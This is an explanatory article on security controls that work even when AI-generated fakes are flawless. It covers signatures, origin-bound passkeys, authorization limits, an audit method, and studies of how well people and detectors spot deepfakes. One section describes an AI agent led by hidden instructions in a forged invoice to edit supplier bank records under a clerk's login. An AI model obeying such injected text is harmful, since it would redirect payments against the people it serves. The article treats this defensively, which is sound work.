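# Safeguards that still work when AI output cannot be told from the genuine

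## What a safeguard can check besides the content

Much everyday protection against fraud and impersonation depends on someone noticing a fake, such as an oddly phrased email or a voice that sounds slightly wrong on the phone. Generative AI can now produce text, voices and images that most people cannot tell from genuine ones, and detection software does not reliably catch what people miss. A content-independent safeguard is a security control whose decision does not depend on how genuine, well made or plausible the content looks. A door lock, for example, opens only with the right key, however trustworthy the person at the door seems. Most of the engineering behind such controls was developed before generative AI to deal with stolen passwords, tapped lines and misbehaving programs, and AI has mainly made these controls more important.

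Payment fraud shows what a safeguard can check besides the content. In December 2024 a fraudster submitted a fake supplier contact form to the city of Baltimore through Workday, a business-administration program. The fraudster persuaded accounts payable employees to change the supplier's bank details, diverting $1.52 million of city money. The city recovered $721,236 and is still out $803,384, according to the inspector general's findings reported in CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*.

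In a worse version, the form and every message after it are flawless, with the right logo and invoice numbers and the supplier's usual sign-off. Reading more carefully does not help the clerk. But the clerk can still answer three questions about the request without judging the text.

A safeguard can check an item's provenance, which is a verifiable record of where it came from and what people or programs did to it on the way. If a request appears to come from a supplier, for example, the safeguard can check which account or key sent it, and whether that account belonged to the supplier before the request arrived or appeared only last week. The name at the bottom of the request isn't evidence of where it came from, because the name is part of the content.

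A safeguard can check what an approval or credential is bound to. An email that says "yes, go ahead" can accompany any payment, but an approval for invoice 4471, for $18,200, to the supplier's account already on file, fits only one. A thief who steals that approval can use it only to pay the supplier. Origin binding is the special case in which a credential or message works with only one named source or destination.

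A safeguard can check what a submission is able to cause. If a form from outside can lead to a change of bank details, a good enough forgery is worth $1.52 million. An accounts office could instead have the form open a ticket, with no further action until someone calls the supplier on a number that was on file before the form came in. Even a convincing forgery would then only open a ticket.

### Keys, hashes, signatures and challenges

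Verifying where something came from over a network requires some cryptography. It starts with a key pair, two numbers that software generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key with everyone. Anyone with the public key can check whether data was signed with the private key, but cannot practically compute the private key from the public one.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. In the widely used SHA-256, the hash is 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of an account number in the file gives a very different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a system can use the hash to stand for the whole file.

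To sign a message digitally, the sender's software hashes it and transforms the hash with the sender's private key. The receiver's software hashes the message again and uses the sender's public key to check that the signature fits. The US standards agency NIST's 2023 *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes signatures mainly as a way to detect unauthorized changes to data and authenticate the signatory. The receiver can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, so the signer cannot easily deny signing later.

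A miniature version of RSA, one of the schemes in the standard, is small enough to work by hand. In this example, the supplier's public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the payment request hashes to 5. The supplier computes 5⁷ = 78,125 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 14, is the signature. The city computes 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If a thief swaps in another account number and the hash becomes 6, the old signature still gives 5 and the check fails.

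The trick works because 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), and raising any number from 0 to 32 to the 21st power and dividing by 33 leaves that same number as the remainder. A thief could recover the 7 by noticing that 33 = 3 × 11. Real keys use a number of more than 600 digits in place of 33, and finding its factors is beyond any practical method. (Real schemes also pad the hash in a prescribed way before signing.)

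However well or badly a request is written, a signature check accepts it if the signature is valid and rejects it otherwise.

The check is only as reliable as the city's reason for believing that the public key belongs to the supplier, however. If the fraudster emails "our new public key" along with the new bank details and the city accepts both, every later signature from the fraudster will verify. So the city has to learn the key in some way the fraudster can't imitate, for example when the two sides sign their contract.

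Someone can also record a signed message and send it again next week, and the signature will still verify. The standard remedy is a one-time challenge, in which the verifier picks a random number, the other side signs it, and the verifier never uses that number again. A recorded answer won't verify later because the next challenge will be different. This exchange is a simple case of what NIST calls an authentication protocol, a defined sequence of messages that shows that the person logging in possesses and controls a valid authenticator (such as a security key or a phone holding a private key).

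Proving possession of a security key doesn't prove that its owner meant to use it. Malware on a laptop could make a plugged-in key sign a challenge while the owner is away. NIST therefore treats authentication intent separately, and some devices establish it by making the user press a button. A challenge alone also doesn't stop a relay attack, in which someone secretly passes messages between two genuine parties and benefits from a real answer to a fresh challenge. Origin binding counters this by including the address of the site the user is visiting in the signed answer, so that the answer won't work on another site.

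### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines what that party is allowed to do. A supplier's sales representative may log in to the city's system with valid credentials and still not be authorized to change where the money goes. Many systems treat a successful login as permission to do anything in the system.

Mistaking AI output for the genuine does more harm when AI agents are involved. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains how agents work. A language model by itself only produces output. To make it an agent, a developer adds a wrapper program with a set of tools, such as reading email or creating calendar entries. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool. To use a tool, the model returns a structured reply naming it. The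 wrapper then runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, without notifying the user. This repeats until the model returns an ordinary answer. In Rescorla's example, a user asks for a meeting with two colleagues. The agent calls one tool to find when they are free and another to send the invitation, then tells the user the meeting is scheduled.

If the same kind of agent can read the city's inbox and edit supplier records, the Baltimore scheme can work without a gullible employee. The agent reads a forged invoice, which is untrusted content, meaning material that someone other than the user or the system's operator may have written. The invoice may contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if the user had given them (prompt injection). When the wrapper then calls the tool, it uses the clerk's login. Authentication correctly confirms that the clerk's agent made the call,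 but it doesn't detect that the instructions came from the invoice.

Rescorla advises treating the model as maximally malicious when analyzing such a system, so that the damage is limited by the tools and rights the wrapper gives it. The designer then no longer has to predict which texts will mislead the model. However, an agent that can do less harm can usually do less work as well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that an agent may open files, retrieve credentials or move money before a human reviewer steps in, so reviewing the output afterwards may be too late.

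### AI-made and unauthorized are different things

For a payment request, the city needs to know whether the right party authorized the change. Whether an AI made the request is mostly irrelevant, because an authorized request can be written with AI and a fraudulent one can be written without it.

Honest senders routinely use AI. Gallup, the polling firm, finds that AI's most common role at work is helping employees with tasks like drafting, revising and finding information. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or substantially modified roughly 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial companies and up to 24% in corporate press releases. These are statistical estimates for whole collections of documents, so they cannot show whether AI was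 used in any single one. They are also two years old, and Liang and colleagues note that the levelling-off they saw in 2024 could partly reflect newer models whose writing is harder to tell from a person's.

Suppose an accounts office has a perfect AI detector, which nobody has in reality, and receives 10,000 supplier messages, 10 of them fraudulent. If the 18% figure holds for the honest messages and AI wrote all 10 frauds, the detector flags about 1,800 honest messages along with the 10 frauds, so only about one alarm in 180 is real. The detector would do even worse if a fraudster typed some of the messages by hand, because it would not flag those.

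Fraudsters succeeded for years without AI. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier, often through a hijacked mailbox, to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 24,768 such complaints, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only 135 of them, with losses of $30.3 million, mentioned AI. That share, about 1% of the losses, is almost certainly too low because victims can report only the AI they recognized, as the FBI notes about investment scams. But even if the true share were twenty times higher, most of the money would have gone to criminals who didn't use AI.

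Criminals who use AI seem to use it more to polish their writing than to change their methods. Columbia Engineering quotes a researcher who led a study of spam and phishing and found that attackers used AI primarily to reduce typos and grammatical errors, while their strategies stayed much the same. This makes typos a less reliable warning sign. A control that checks which account sent a request and what the request can trigger works the same way whether or not AI wrote the email.

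Whether an AI made something matters in its own right when the content is offered as evidence of an event, like a photograph of a dented car in an insurance claim. The policyholder may be who they say they are and entitled to file, but the dent may still be fictional. Detection can be of some use there. Abhilasha Bhargav-Spantzel and Ibrahim Waziri, two security practitioners writing in the RSA Conference's *The Death of Human Verification*, grant that detection raises an attacker's cost per attempt, but argue that it gains time, not certainty. They would rather see the effort go into proof of origin, proof of personhood and narrowly limited authority for machines. Their opinion piece is more confident about human reviewers than its evidence supports, but its distinction between raising costs and establishing facts is sound.

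### Where the tools come from

Three bodies of work supply most of the machinery, and each is strongest on a different one of the three questions.

A safeguard can check where a message came from by using an authenticated channel, a tool from cryptography. Each message on such a channel provably comes from the holder of a known key or account, as in an encrypted messaging app whose users have compared keys.

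Web authentication's main contribution is binding a login credential to one site's address, so that it works nowhere else. US government rules already favor this approach. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* make phishing resistance mandatory at the highest of three assurance levels.

Object-capability systems, which date back to operating-system research in the 1960s, limit what a program can do. A program can act on a resource only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies the resource and grants the right to use it in specified ways. An agent without a capability for the supplier records cannot edit them, even if an invoice misleads it into trying.

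### What a valid check leaves open

All of these mechanisms share a limit. A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key on a particular message, but not that the message is true or that the key's owner signed it. Rescorla points out that if cameras sign their pictures, an attacker who extracts the key from one camera can put a valid label on an AI-generated image. Email has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues describe attackers who take over genuine accounts and send fraudulent messages from them in a style adapted to the owner. These messages can pass the technical sender checks because they come from the right account. Narrow binding and limited authority still help, since they restrict what a thief can do with a stolen account.

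Checks on credentials and permissions help much less when the right person, using the right key, authorizes a harmful action. Investment fraud is the largest category of loss in the FBI's figures, at $8.6 billion, almost three times the total for business email compromise. In the typical cryptocurrency version, criminals spend a long time winning the victim's trust and show them invented profits on a fake trading platform. The victim then sends the money from their own account, so a bank could verify every credential and permission and find nothing wrong. A waiting period or a cap on transfers to new recipients might reduce the loss, but it would inconvenience customers with honest reasons to hurry and wouldn't reveal that the investment doesn't exist.

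## Finding the checks that fail when fakes are perfect

Organizations often don't know which of their controls depend on someone noticing a fake. A policy may say "verify the caller's identity" without saying how, and the employee falls back on a familiar voice or a plausible story. An audit can find these checks in four steps:

1. List the decisions that would be costly or hard to undo if the organization made them for the wrong person, such as paying an invoice, resetting a password or releasing medical records.
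2. For each decision, write down the evidence that staff or software accept in practice. Include what they accept when the normal route breaks down, for example when a customer has lost her phone.
3. Apply the perfect-forgery test. Suppose an attacker can produce any text, voice, face, video or document, flawlessly and for free. Would the check still stop the attacker?
4. Mark the check as safe, failing or mixed. A mixed check holds on some routes and fails on others.

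The attacker in step 3 can defeat any check that depends on something looking or sounding right, but no others. Imitating the finance director perfectly does not give the attacker the director's phone or the private key stored on it. Stealing those is a different attack with different defenses. If the auditor assumes the attacker has stolen keys as well, nearly every check fails and the audit no longer helps anyone choose between checks.

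*The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) lists kinds of evidence to look for in step 2, which institutions came to rely on when they were hard to fake. They include a recognized face or voice and paperwork that looks real. A less obvious one is the assumption that a person has time to review the important items. An office that can examine ten doubtful claims a day may have a sound procedure and still fail when a thousand convincing ones arrive.

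### Five common checks

| Check | Evidence accepted | If forgery were perfect and free | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice recognition at a bank | The caller's voice matches a stored recording | A cloned voice matches too | Failing |
| Video identity check | A face on camera matches the photo on an identity document | The attacker generates both the face and the document | Failing |
| Help-desk password reset | A code sent to a phone on file or, failing that, personal details and a plausible story | The code still goes to the real owner, but the story works | Mixed |
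| Staff training against phishing | An employee notices something odd | There is nothing odd to notice | Failing |
| Dual-signature rule | Two people approve the payment | It holds if the second person has separate evidence, and fails if both read the same forged request | Mixed |

A bank can keep using voice recognition if its security depends mainly on another check. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) suggest in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that voice matching and anti-spoofing software can help when a bank or other user combines them with strong authentication. An attacker with a perfect voice clone then passes the voice check but not the other authentication.

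The video check has two weak points. *The End of Trust* (Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday, 2026) reports that software can already generate passport and driver's license images good enough to pass automated document checks. The RSA Conference piece notes that attackers can also skip the camera and feed synthetic video straight into the verification software.

Help desks show why step 2 covers exceptions. Suppose employees normally log in with a security key, but a caller who claims to have "lost everything at the airport" can talk an agent into a reset. The login system is only as strong as the agent's judgment of that story. Attackers can choose the weaker route, so a mixed check needs fixing almost as urgently as a failing one. The 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, which Zafar and colleagues cite as a breach that began with deception, cost the company about $100 million.

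Training fails, according to the same paper, because it teaches staff to look for signs that are disappearing, such as poor grammar, generic greetings and unusual urgency. These were mostly by-products of writing one message for thousands of people. Trained employees may also become overconfident. The paper counts mismatched sender addresses among the disappearing signs, but better writing doesn't fix those, because they depend on where a message came from. Training can also work if it teaches employees to follow a fixed procedure for every payment request, whether or not they suspect anything.

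### The Arup payments

The British engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 by relying on checks of this kind. In mid-January, an employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, asking for a secret transaction, according to SCMP's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. The employee had doubts, but these waned once he joined a video conference and saw what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, though everyone else in the meeting was fake, according to Chen and Hu's *Deep sham* (2024).

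The forgery was crude in that the meeting was apparently pre-recorded. *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police view that the fraudsters made the recording from public video and audio of the officer, so there was no actual interaction. The victim recalled that the "CFO" spent most of the time giving instructions and ended the meeting in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. The fraudsters then continued by instant message, and over a week the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five bank accounts. A Macao government notice says that staff realized what had happened only when they later communicated with headquarters.

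An auditor would have listed at least two decisions here: accepting that the chief financial officer wanted the transaction, and releasing each payment. The evidence for the first was a sender's name, then the faces and voices in a meeting. The evidence for the second was a series of messages from the same supposed officer. All of this evidence fails the perfect-forgery test. The colleagues in the meeting probably seemed to confirm the request independently, but they came from the same source as the supposed officer, so they added no evidence.

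Before the first transfer, nobody contacted London through a number or account the firm already had. Public reports also don't mention an independent second approver or a limit on payments to new accounts. Arup declined to give details during the investigation, so such controls may have existed and failed. The transfers averaged about $1.7 million. If they were of similar size, a call to headquarters after the first one would have saved almost $24 million.

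Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that none of the firm's systems were compromised, and called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering." Security software that looks for intruders therefore had nothing to find. Greig later tried making a live deepfake of himself with open-source software, which took about 45 minutes and "wasn't particularly convincing."

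The police advice in the Hong Kong government reply is a good example to audit. The police suggest asking the person on screen to turn their head, testing them with questions, and verifying with a phone call when a relative or friend asks for money. The head turn and the questions would probably have exposed the Arup recording, but a good enough live fake can turn its head and answer. The phone call still works if the employee dials a number that was already on file.

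### How well people tell fakes from the real thing

The perfect-forgery test does not seem too pessimistic for voices, since listeners in one study missed most clones. In the peer-reviewed *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, participants heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median participant answered "same person" in 83.3% of trials. The median was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1% for clips of two different but similar speakers, so participants weren't just answering "same person" every time.

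*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another peer-reviewed study, cautions that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original voice well, like a partner or friend. The study's participants did not know the speakers. This is some comfort for families, but less help to a bank clerk or to an employee who has rarely spoken to a chief financial officer on another continent.

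Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments about single clips, roughly half of them real. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, nearly the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. But they recognized only 64.1% of the real clips as real, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing artifacts and have simply become more suspicious. That seems too generous. Suspicion alone would have raised the share of fakes caught as well, and it didn't rise, so the players were probably also worse at telling the two apart. (The fakes were different ones from 2021, and the game showed players the easy ones less often.)

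The same game also trained its players by showing them the right answer after every clip, which is more feedback than most staff ever get. Accuracy was 67.0% in the first five rounds and 71.0% among people who had played more than 15 rounds, and it levelled off after about 20. Some of that gain may come from weaker players quitting early.

Fake faces are no easier to detect. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies and finds that untrained people often perform close to chance on high-quality fakes.

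How well people spot fake videos depends heavily on which fakes they see. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants were right about 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were just as confident about the deepfakes as the real videos, so asking an employee "are you sure?" wouldn't have separated the two. Newer fakes are harder to spot. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second silent clips of one person speaking. They recognized 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent video generators.

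When one of those generators worked from the first frame of a real video, they labelled only 25.2% of its clips as fake. They also labelled 24.0% of the real clips as fake, so in practice they could not tell these forgeries from real video by eye. The figure for the forgeries comes from only 107 answers, and a longer clip with sound would give people more clues.

Vendors' surveys sound more alarming. The RSA Conference piece cites a 2025 study by iProov in which one participant in a thousand judged every item correctly. iProov sells identity verification, so it benefits when people doubt their ability to spot fakes. A perfect score is also a harsh measure, since someone who is right 70% of the time would get all of twenty items right less than once in a thousand attempts.

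### How well software does

Müller and Choong ran their own detector alongside the game, and it was right 94.5% of the time overall but only 83.7% of the time on speech from the kind of model that dominates open-source voice cloning. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the fakes came largely from public collections and its training data was also partly public. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.

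Detectors tend to do much worse on fakes unlike the ones they were trained on. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published video detectors on new videos. All nine had been trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. Each detector's score, called AUROC, is the percentage chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. Random guessing scores 50, and a perfect detector scores 100. One detector that had scored 94.3 on an earlier set of face swaps and animated faces fell to 49.8 on the new videos. The best of the nine scored 69.7.

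Retraining recovered much of this loss. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from a single newer generator, it scored at least 93.1 on three of the four commercial generators, none of which it had trained on. It scored only 69.9 on the fourth, and training it on clips from a different generator lowered its average score. A company buying a detector therefore needs to know which generators the detector has been tested on recently, but the company can't know which generator the next attacker will use.

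Software can sometimes detect fakes that fool people. Clips that volunteers could hardly tell from real footage were among the easier ones for several detectors, which scored around 80 on them.

### The argument from cheap deception

Zafar and colleagues think all of this follows from a change in costs. For decades, they argue, an attacker had to choose between quality and quantity. A convincing impersonation took weeks of research into one target, while crude mass-market scams could reach far more people. Defenders relied on this tradeoff without saying so. Filters could catch the crude messages, and training could teach people to spot the usual slips. A callback procedure only had to cost more to beat than most attackers stood to gain.

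The paper argues that AI agents free attackers from choosing between tailoring a scam to each victim and reaching many victims. A single program can collect public data about a target, work out the target's weaknesses, build a persona, hold the conversation and take the money, then use what it learned on the next target. Adding another well-researched victim takes almost no extra effort. Better detectors won't solve this, because a detector has to recognize the output of every generator, including future ones, while a generator only has to get past the detectors in use today. The paper concludes that systems should judge an action by what it would do, regardless of who is behind it, and limit the damage through measures such as caps and delays.

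The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so its argument depends on other evidence. The drop from 94.3 to 49.8 supports it, since the argument implies that a detector will do worse on generators it hasn't seen. But the retraining results don't fit the claim that detection is hopeless, because a fairly small update restored much of the performance on several commercial systems. Defenders are behind and have to keep updating their detectors to catch up.

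The historical part of the argument is weaker. The paper cites FBI figures of $55.5 billion in actual and attempted losses from business email compromise between October 2013 and December 2023. Most of that period came before good generative AI. So the difficulty of convincing deception limited how many attacks people could mount, but it never made the checks sound. Arup's employee fell for a recording that couldn't answer a question. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm* (2026) reported that a chief executive had transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers impersonated the company's chairman on WhatsApp. Past losses already show that organizations have reason to fix their payment processes before fakes become perfect.

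It is hard to say whether costs have already collapsed in practice. Some individual cases are large. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports US charges over a scheme that allegedly used fake voices and video of executives and lawyers. Counts of cases are less reliable. The identity-verification company Sumsub reported a tenfold rise in deepfake cases in Hong Kong in early 2024, a figure Chen and Hu repeat. Hong Kong police, who had kept separate statistics since 2023, had received only three reports of deepfake fraud by the end of May 2024. Sumsub may be counting attempts that never became crimes, but it also has a commercial interest in reporting high numbers because it sells protection against deepfakes.

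The paper goes too far in treating verification in general as unreliable. It groups credentials and tokens with documents and biometrics, as if all of them had become easy to fake. Cloning the finance director's voice gets an attacker no closer to the director's private key. The perfect-forgery test separates checks that a perfect imitation would defeat from those it wouldn't, and much of what a designer can do depends on that distinction.

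Part of the proposed replacement also relies on detection. Zafar and colleagues want platforms to look for patterns across many accounts, such as near-identical listings or deals that always stop once the deposit is paid. That may work for a while, but an attacker who can forge listings for free can also vary them. The researchers acknowledge that a capable attacker could approach normal patterns, and that a platform already full of fake accounts has no clean baseline for comparison. They also acknowledge that this method can detect little in a relay attack, because the conversation itself is genuine. Caps and delays still limit the loss in that case.

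### What detectors are still good for

An imperfect detector still forces an attacker to make more attempts, but how much this helps depends on the time and money each attempt takes. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes, independently each time, so an attacker needs 20 attempts on average for one success. If each attempt takes a skilled person a week, the fraud now takes 20 weeks, and many criminals would look elsewhere. If software makes each attempt for a dollar, the attacker spends $20 to obtain a payment, and the payments at Arup averaged $1.7 million. The detector helps much more when a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker, for example when one flagged call locks the account and starts an investigation.

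Young and colleagues say they "can speculate" that Microsoft's own detectors are right about 95% of the time or more, but only for generators the detector knows and media that nobody has altered to fool it. Off-the-shelf image detectors do far worse, with precision below 70% on difficult tests, meaning more than three in ten of their alarms are false. Against deliberate attacks, some detectors set to raise few false alarms catch less than 70% of deepfakes, and in some cases less than 30%. When the Microsoft team trained a detector on images made to fool it, the success rate of such attacks fell from 41% to 2%, though the team expects this to stop mainly the less sophisticated attackers. Microsoft has an interest in both detection and signed media records, since it builds detectors and co-founded the coalition behind the leading standard for such records.

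The report's strongest case for detectors is in forensics, where an investigator can compare several tools, knows how each one tends to fail, and has days to examine one disputed video, while a clerk has a caller waiting. Detection can also be the only option when a file has no signed record of its origin, as is normal for material made with open-source generators. An attacker who can query a detector freely can keep adjusting a fake until it passes, so Young and colleagues recommend giving trusted partners a limited number of queries and hiding the confidence scores.

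They also describe a paradox in which people trust a better detector more, so the fakes it misses do more harm. A payment office can avoid most of this harm by using the detector only to hold payments for further checks, never to release them.

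## Signing in: credentials bound to a website's address

A password does not protect against a perfectly forged sign-in page. If an attacker copies the page exactly, only the address at the top of the browser window differs, and anyone who overlooks it types a working password into the attacker's page. With WebAuthn, a web standard for signing in with key pairs, software checks the address for the user.

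The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, published the current version, *Web Authentication* (2026), in August. WebAuthn governs the exchange between a website and a browser. A companion protocol, CTAP, governs the exchange between the browser and the authenticator, the device or program that holds the private keys. An authenticator can be a phone, a laptop with a fingerprint reader, a password manager or a USB security key. WebAuthn and CTAP together make up FIDO2.

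A passkey is a WebAuthn credential that the authenticator can find without the user typing a username. Many passkeys sync across a person's devices through an Apple, Google or Microsoft account, while device-bound passkeys stay on the device that made them.

### Creating a key for one site

Suppose Dana, a clerk in a city accounts office, creates a passkey for the office's payment portal at example.com.

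1. The portal's server picks a random number, the challenge, and sends it to Dana's browser with her account details and a site identifier. This identifier (the standard's term is RP ID, for "relying party") is the domain name on which the new key will work.
2. The browser checks that the page may use that identifier. A page at login.example.com may use login.example.com or example.com, but not "com" alone or another company's domain.
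3. The authenticator asks Dana to confirm, for example with a fingerprint. It then generates a new key pair and stores the private key together with the site identifier.
4. The browser passes the public key to the server, which files it under Dana's account.

The portal never holds a secret that could sign Dana in, so a thief who copies its database gets only public keys.

Registration is vulnerable because the server has to accept the public key it receives as Dana's. W3C warns that someone who gets malicious code into the portal's page could substitute their own key. Dana's real key would then fail at her next sign-in, which might reveal the swap, unless the attacker tampered with that sign-in too. An employer can instead load a passkey onto a security key and mail it to the employee, with a temporary PIN sent separately. Registration then doesn't involve the employee's browser, but someone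 has to buy, prepare and ship the security keys.

### Signing in, step by step

When Dana comes back the next morning, the server needs evidence that she holds the private key and is using it on the right site.

1. The server sends a fresh random challenge. W3C recommends at least 16 bytes, which makes guessing hopeless.
2. The browser writes a short record called the client data. It contains the type of operation, the challenge and the origin of the page that made the request, meaning its protocol, domain and port. The browser fills in the origin itself, and the page's code cannot change it.
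3. The browser hashes the client data with SHA-256 and sends the hash to the authenticator along with the site identifier.
4. The authenticator sets aside every key that it stored under a different identifier. If one is left, it asks Dana to confirm.
5. The authenticator assembles its own record, the authenticator data. This holds a 32-byte hash of the site identifier, one byte of flags (such as whether someone touched the device) and a four-byte signature counter. It joins this record to the hash from the browser and signs the result:

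   signature = Sign(private key, authenticatorData ‖ SHA-256(clientDataJSON))

6. The server checks the type, challenge, origin, site identifier hash and flags against what it expects. It then hashes the client data again and verifies the signature with Dana's stored public key.

The symbol ‖ means "followed by," and clientDataJSON is the client data written out as text. Without optional extras, the authenticator signs 37 + 32 = 69 bytes. The site's address goes into those bytes twice, through the browser's record of the origin and through the hashed identifier.

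### A perfect copy at the wrong address

An attacker now builds a flawless copy of the portal, hosts it at examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and gets Dana to open it. The attacker then carries out a relay attack, in which a program behind the copy starts a sign-in at the real portal, receives a genuine challenge and passes it to Dana's browser.

If the fake page requests a signature under the identifier example.com, the browser returns an error without contacting the authenticator, because the identifier doesn't match the page's actual domain. If the page requests a signature under examp1e.com instead, the browser allows the request, but the authenticator has no key under that name and also returns an error. Even if Dana is completely convinced and willing to press any button on the page, the attacker gets no signature.

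The server's checks are a second layer, in case an authenticator is faulty and signs with Dana's real key anyway:

| Field | Real sign-in | Sign-in relayed through the copy | Server's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Sign-in | Sign-in | Passes |
| Challenge | The server's fresh number | The same number, passed along | Passes |
| Origin | example.com | examp1e.com | Fails |
| Site identifier hash | Hash of example.com | Hash of examp1e.com | Fails |
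| User-present flag | Set | Set | Passes |
| Signature | Fits the data | Fits only the unedited data | Fails if the attacker corrects any field |

If the attacker changes the origin in the client data to example.com before forwarding it, the signature check fails because the client data no longer matches the hash the authenticator signed. Tricking Dana into creating a new passkey on the fake site doesn't help either, because the real server doesn't have the new passkey's public key.

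The address rule has one deliberate exception, for companies with several domains. A company can publish a list of its domains at its main address, and browsers that support the feature will let one passkey work on all of them. Browsers can limit how many different names the list covers, but they must allow at least five. An attacker can't add examp1e.com to the list without control of the main site. Still, the company has to keep control of every domain on the list, because a stranger who bought a lapsed one could ask customers' browsers for valid signatures. Malicious code on the genuine site is worse because it runs at the right address, and W3C warns that it can undo all of WebAuthn's guarantees.

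### Why a one-time code is weaker

Many sites send a six-digit code by text message, or have an app generate one, as a second step after the password. The code is fresh, like a challenge, but contains no address. If Dana types 481502 into the copy at examp1e.com, the attacker's program can enter it at the real portal a few seconds later, and the server cannot tell that someone other than Dana entered it.

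The attacker may not need a website. A caller with the cloned voice of someone in the IT department can say that the portal is locking accounts and ask Dana to read out the code. A more convincing caller will get more codes. Dana can't read out a passkey signature because she never sees one, and her browser won't treat examp1e.com as example.com, however convincing the caller is. But the caller can still persuade her to use her old password instead, or to install a program.

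### What the proofs cover

*FIDO2, CTAP 2.1, and WebAuthn 2*, by Bindel, Cremers and Zhao, proves that a server accepts a sign-in only if it came from the one genuine authenticator session that belongs to it. The proof assumes that the attacker controls every connection during sign-in but that all connections are authentic during registration, so it doesn't cover an attacker swapping in their own key at registration.

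An earlier proof by Barbosa and colleagues relied on keys that manufacturers build into authenticators to identify the model. It assumed each authenticator had its own key, but at least 100,000 devices share one, and the most widely used mode of WebAuthn doesn't use these keys. A proof by Bindel and colleagues covers that mode, but it concerns the previous version of the standard, so it doesn't cover the list of related domains.

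A proof about the protocol also does little to show that signing in from an infected computer is safe. Yadav and Seamons's *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) describes another formal analysis that did include malware, in which FIDO2 was not provably secure against it.

### Two attacks that worked

Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, built two working attacks on passkeys. Each began with a victim's computer that the attacker had already tampered with.

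The first attack put a fake website at the right address. Browsers trust a list of certificate authorities, organizations that vouch for which server belongs to which domain. The researchers added a false authority to the list in the victim's Firefox browser, joined the victim's local network and redirected traffic for linear.app, a project-management site, to their own server. The browser accepted that server as genuine and recorded the origin as linear.app, and the authenticator signed the challenge. The researchers had fetched the challenge from the real site, so they could use the signature to sign in there as the victim. Origin binding did not stop the attack because it checks the domain name and relies on the browser to verify which server is behind it.

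For the second attack, the researchers altered KeePassXC, a password manager that keeps passkeys on the user's computer, so that it always produced a key pair they already knew. After the victim created a passkey for a Google account, the researchers could sign in to it with the same private key.

The researchers rate both attacks as medium to hard and conclude that passkeys largely deserve their reputation for resisting phishing. That seems right, though the ratings are their own judgment. They did not measure how much time or money the attacks take, and they tried each attack on one setup. They carried out the first attack by hand, including editing the final request, but expect a real attacker to automate it. The attacker would still have to get into the victim's computer and, for the first attack, onto the local network too.

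One attack in their review needs no malware. Some people sign in on a computer by scanning a QR code with their phone, which then connects to that computer over Bluetooth. In work by Kim and colleagues, an attacker starts a sign-in at the real site and shows its QR code on a fake page. When the victim scans the code, the phone connects to the attacker's machine and approves the attacker's sign-in. The attacker has to be within Bluetooth range, for example in the same café, so the attack can't be carried out from far away.

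### How many sites offer passkeys

Before passkeys, a standard called U2F used physical security keys as a second step after a password. The early practical experience came from companies that gave these keys to staff. The cryptographic keys never left the physical device, so those early results are a poor guide to passkeys that sync through the cloud.

In *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026) tried to scan the 100,000 most popular websites and found passkey support on 11.3% of those they could scan. Among the top 100 sites, 20% offered passkeys, compared with 6.9% of sites ranked between 50,000 and 100,000.

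The 11.3% includes sites that merely offer a button such as "Sign in with Google," because the user may have a passkey at Google. About three quarters of the sites counted have the Google button. Google tells these sites that the user has signed in, but not whether they used a passkey or a password. So the figure probably overstates how many sites have built their own passkey support. But the scanner also missed 20 of 163 sites that a public directory lists as supporting passkeys, partly because some sites show the option only to people who already have an account. The ranking of sites dates from March 2025, and adoption has probably grown since.

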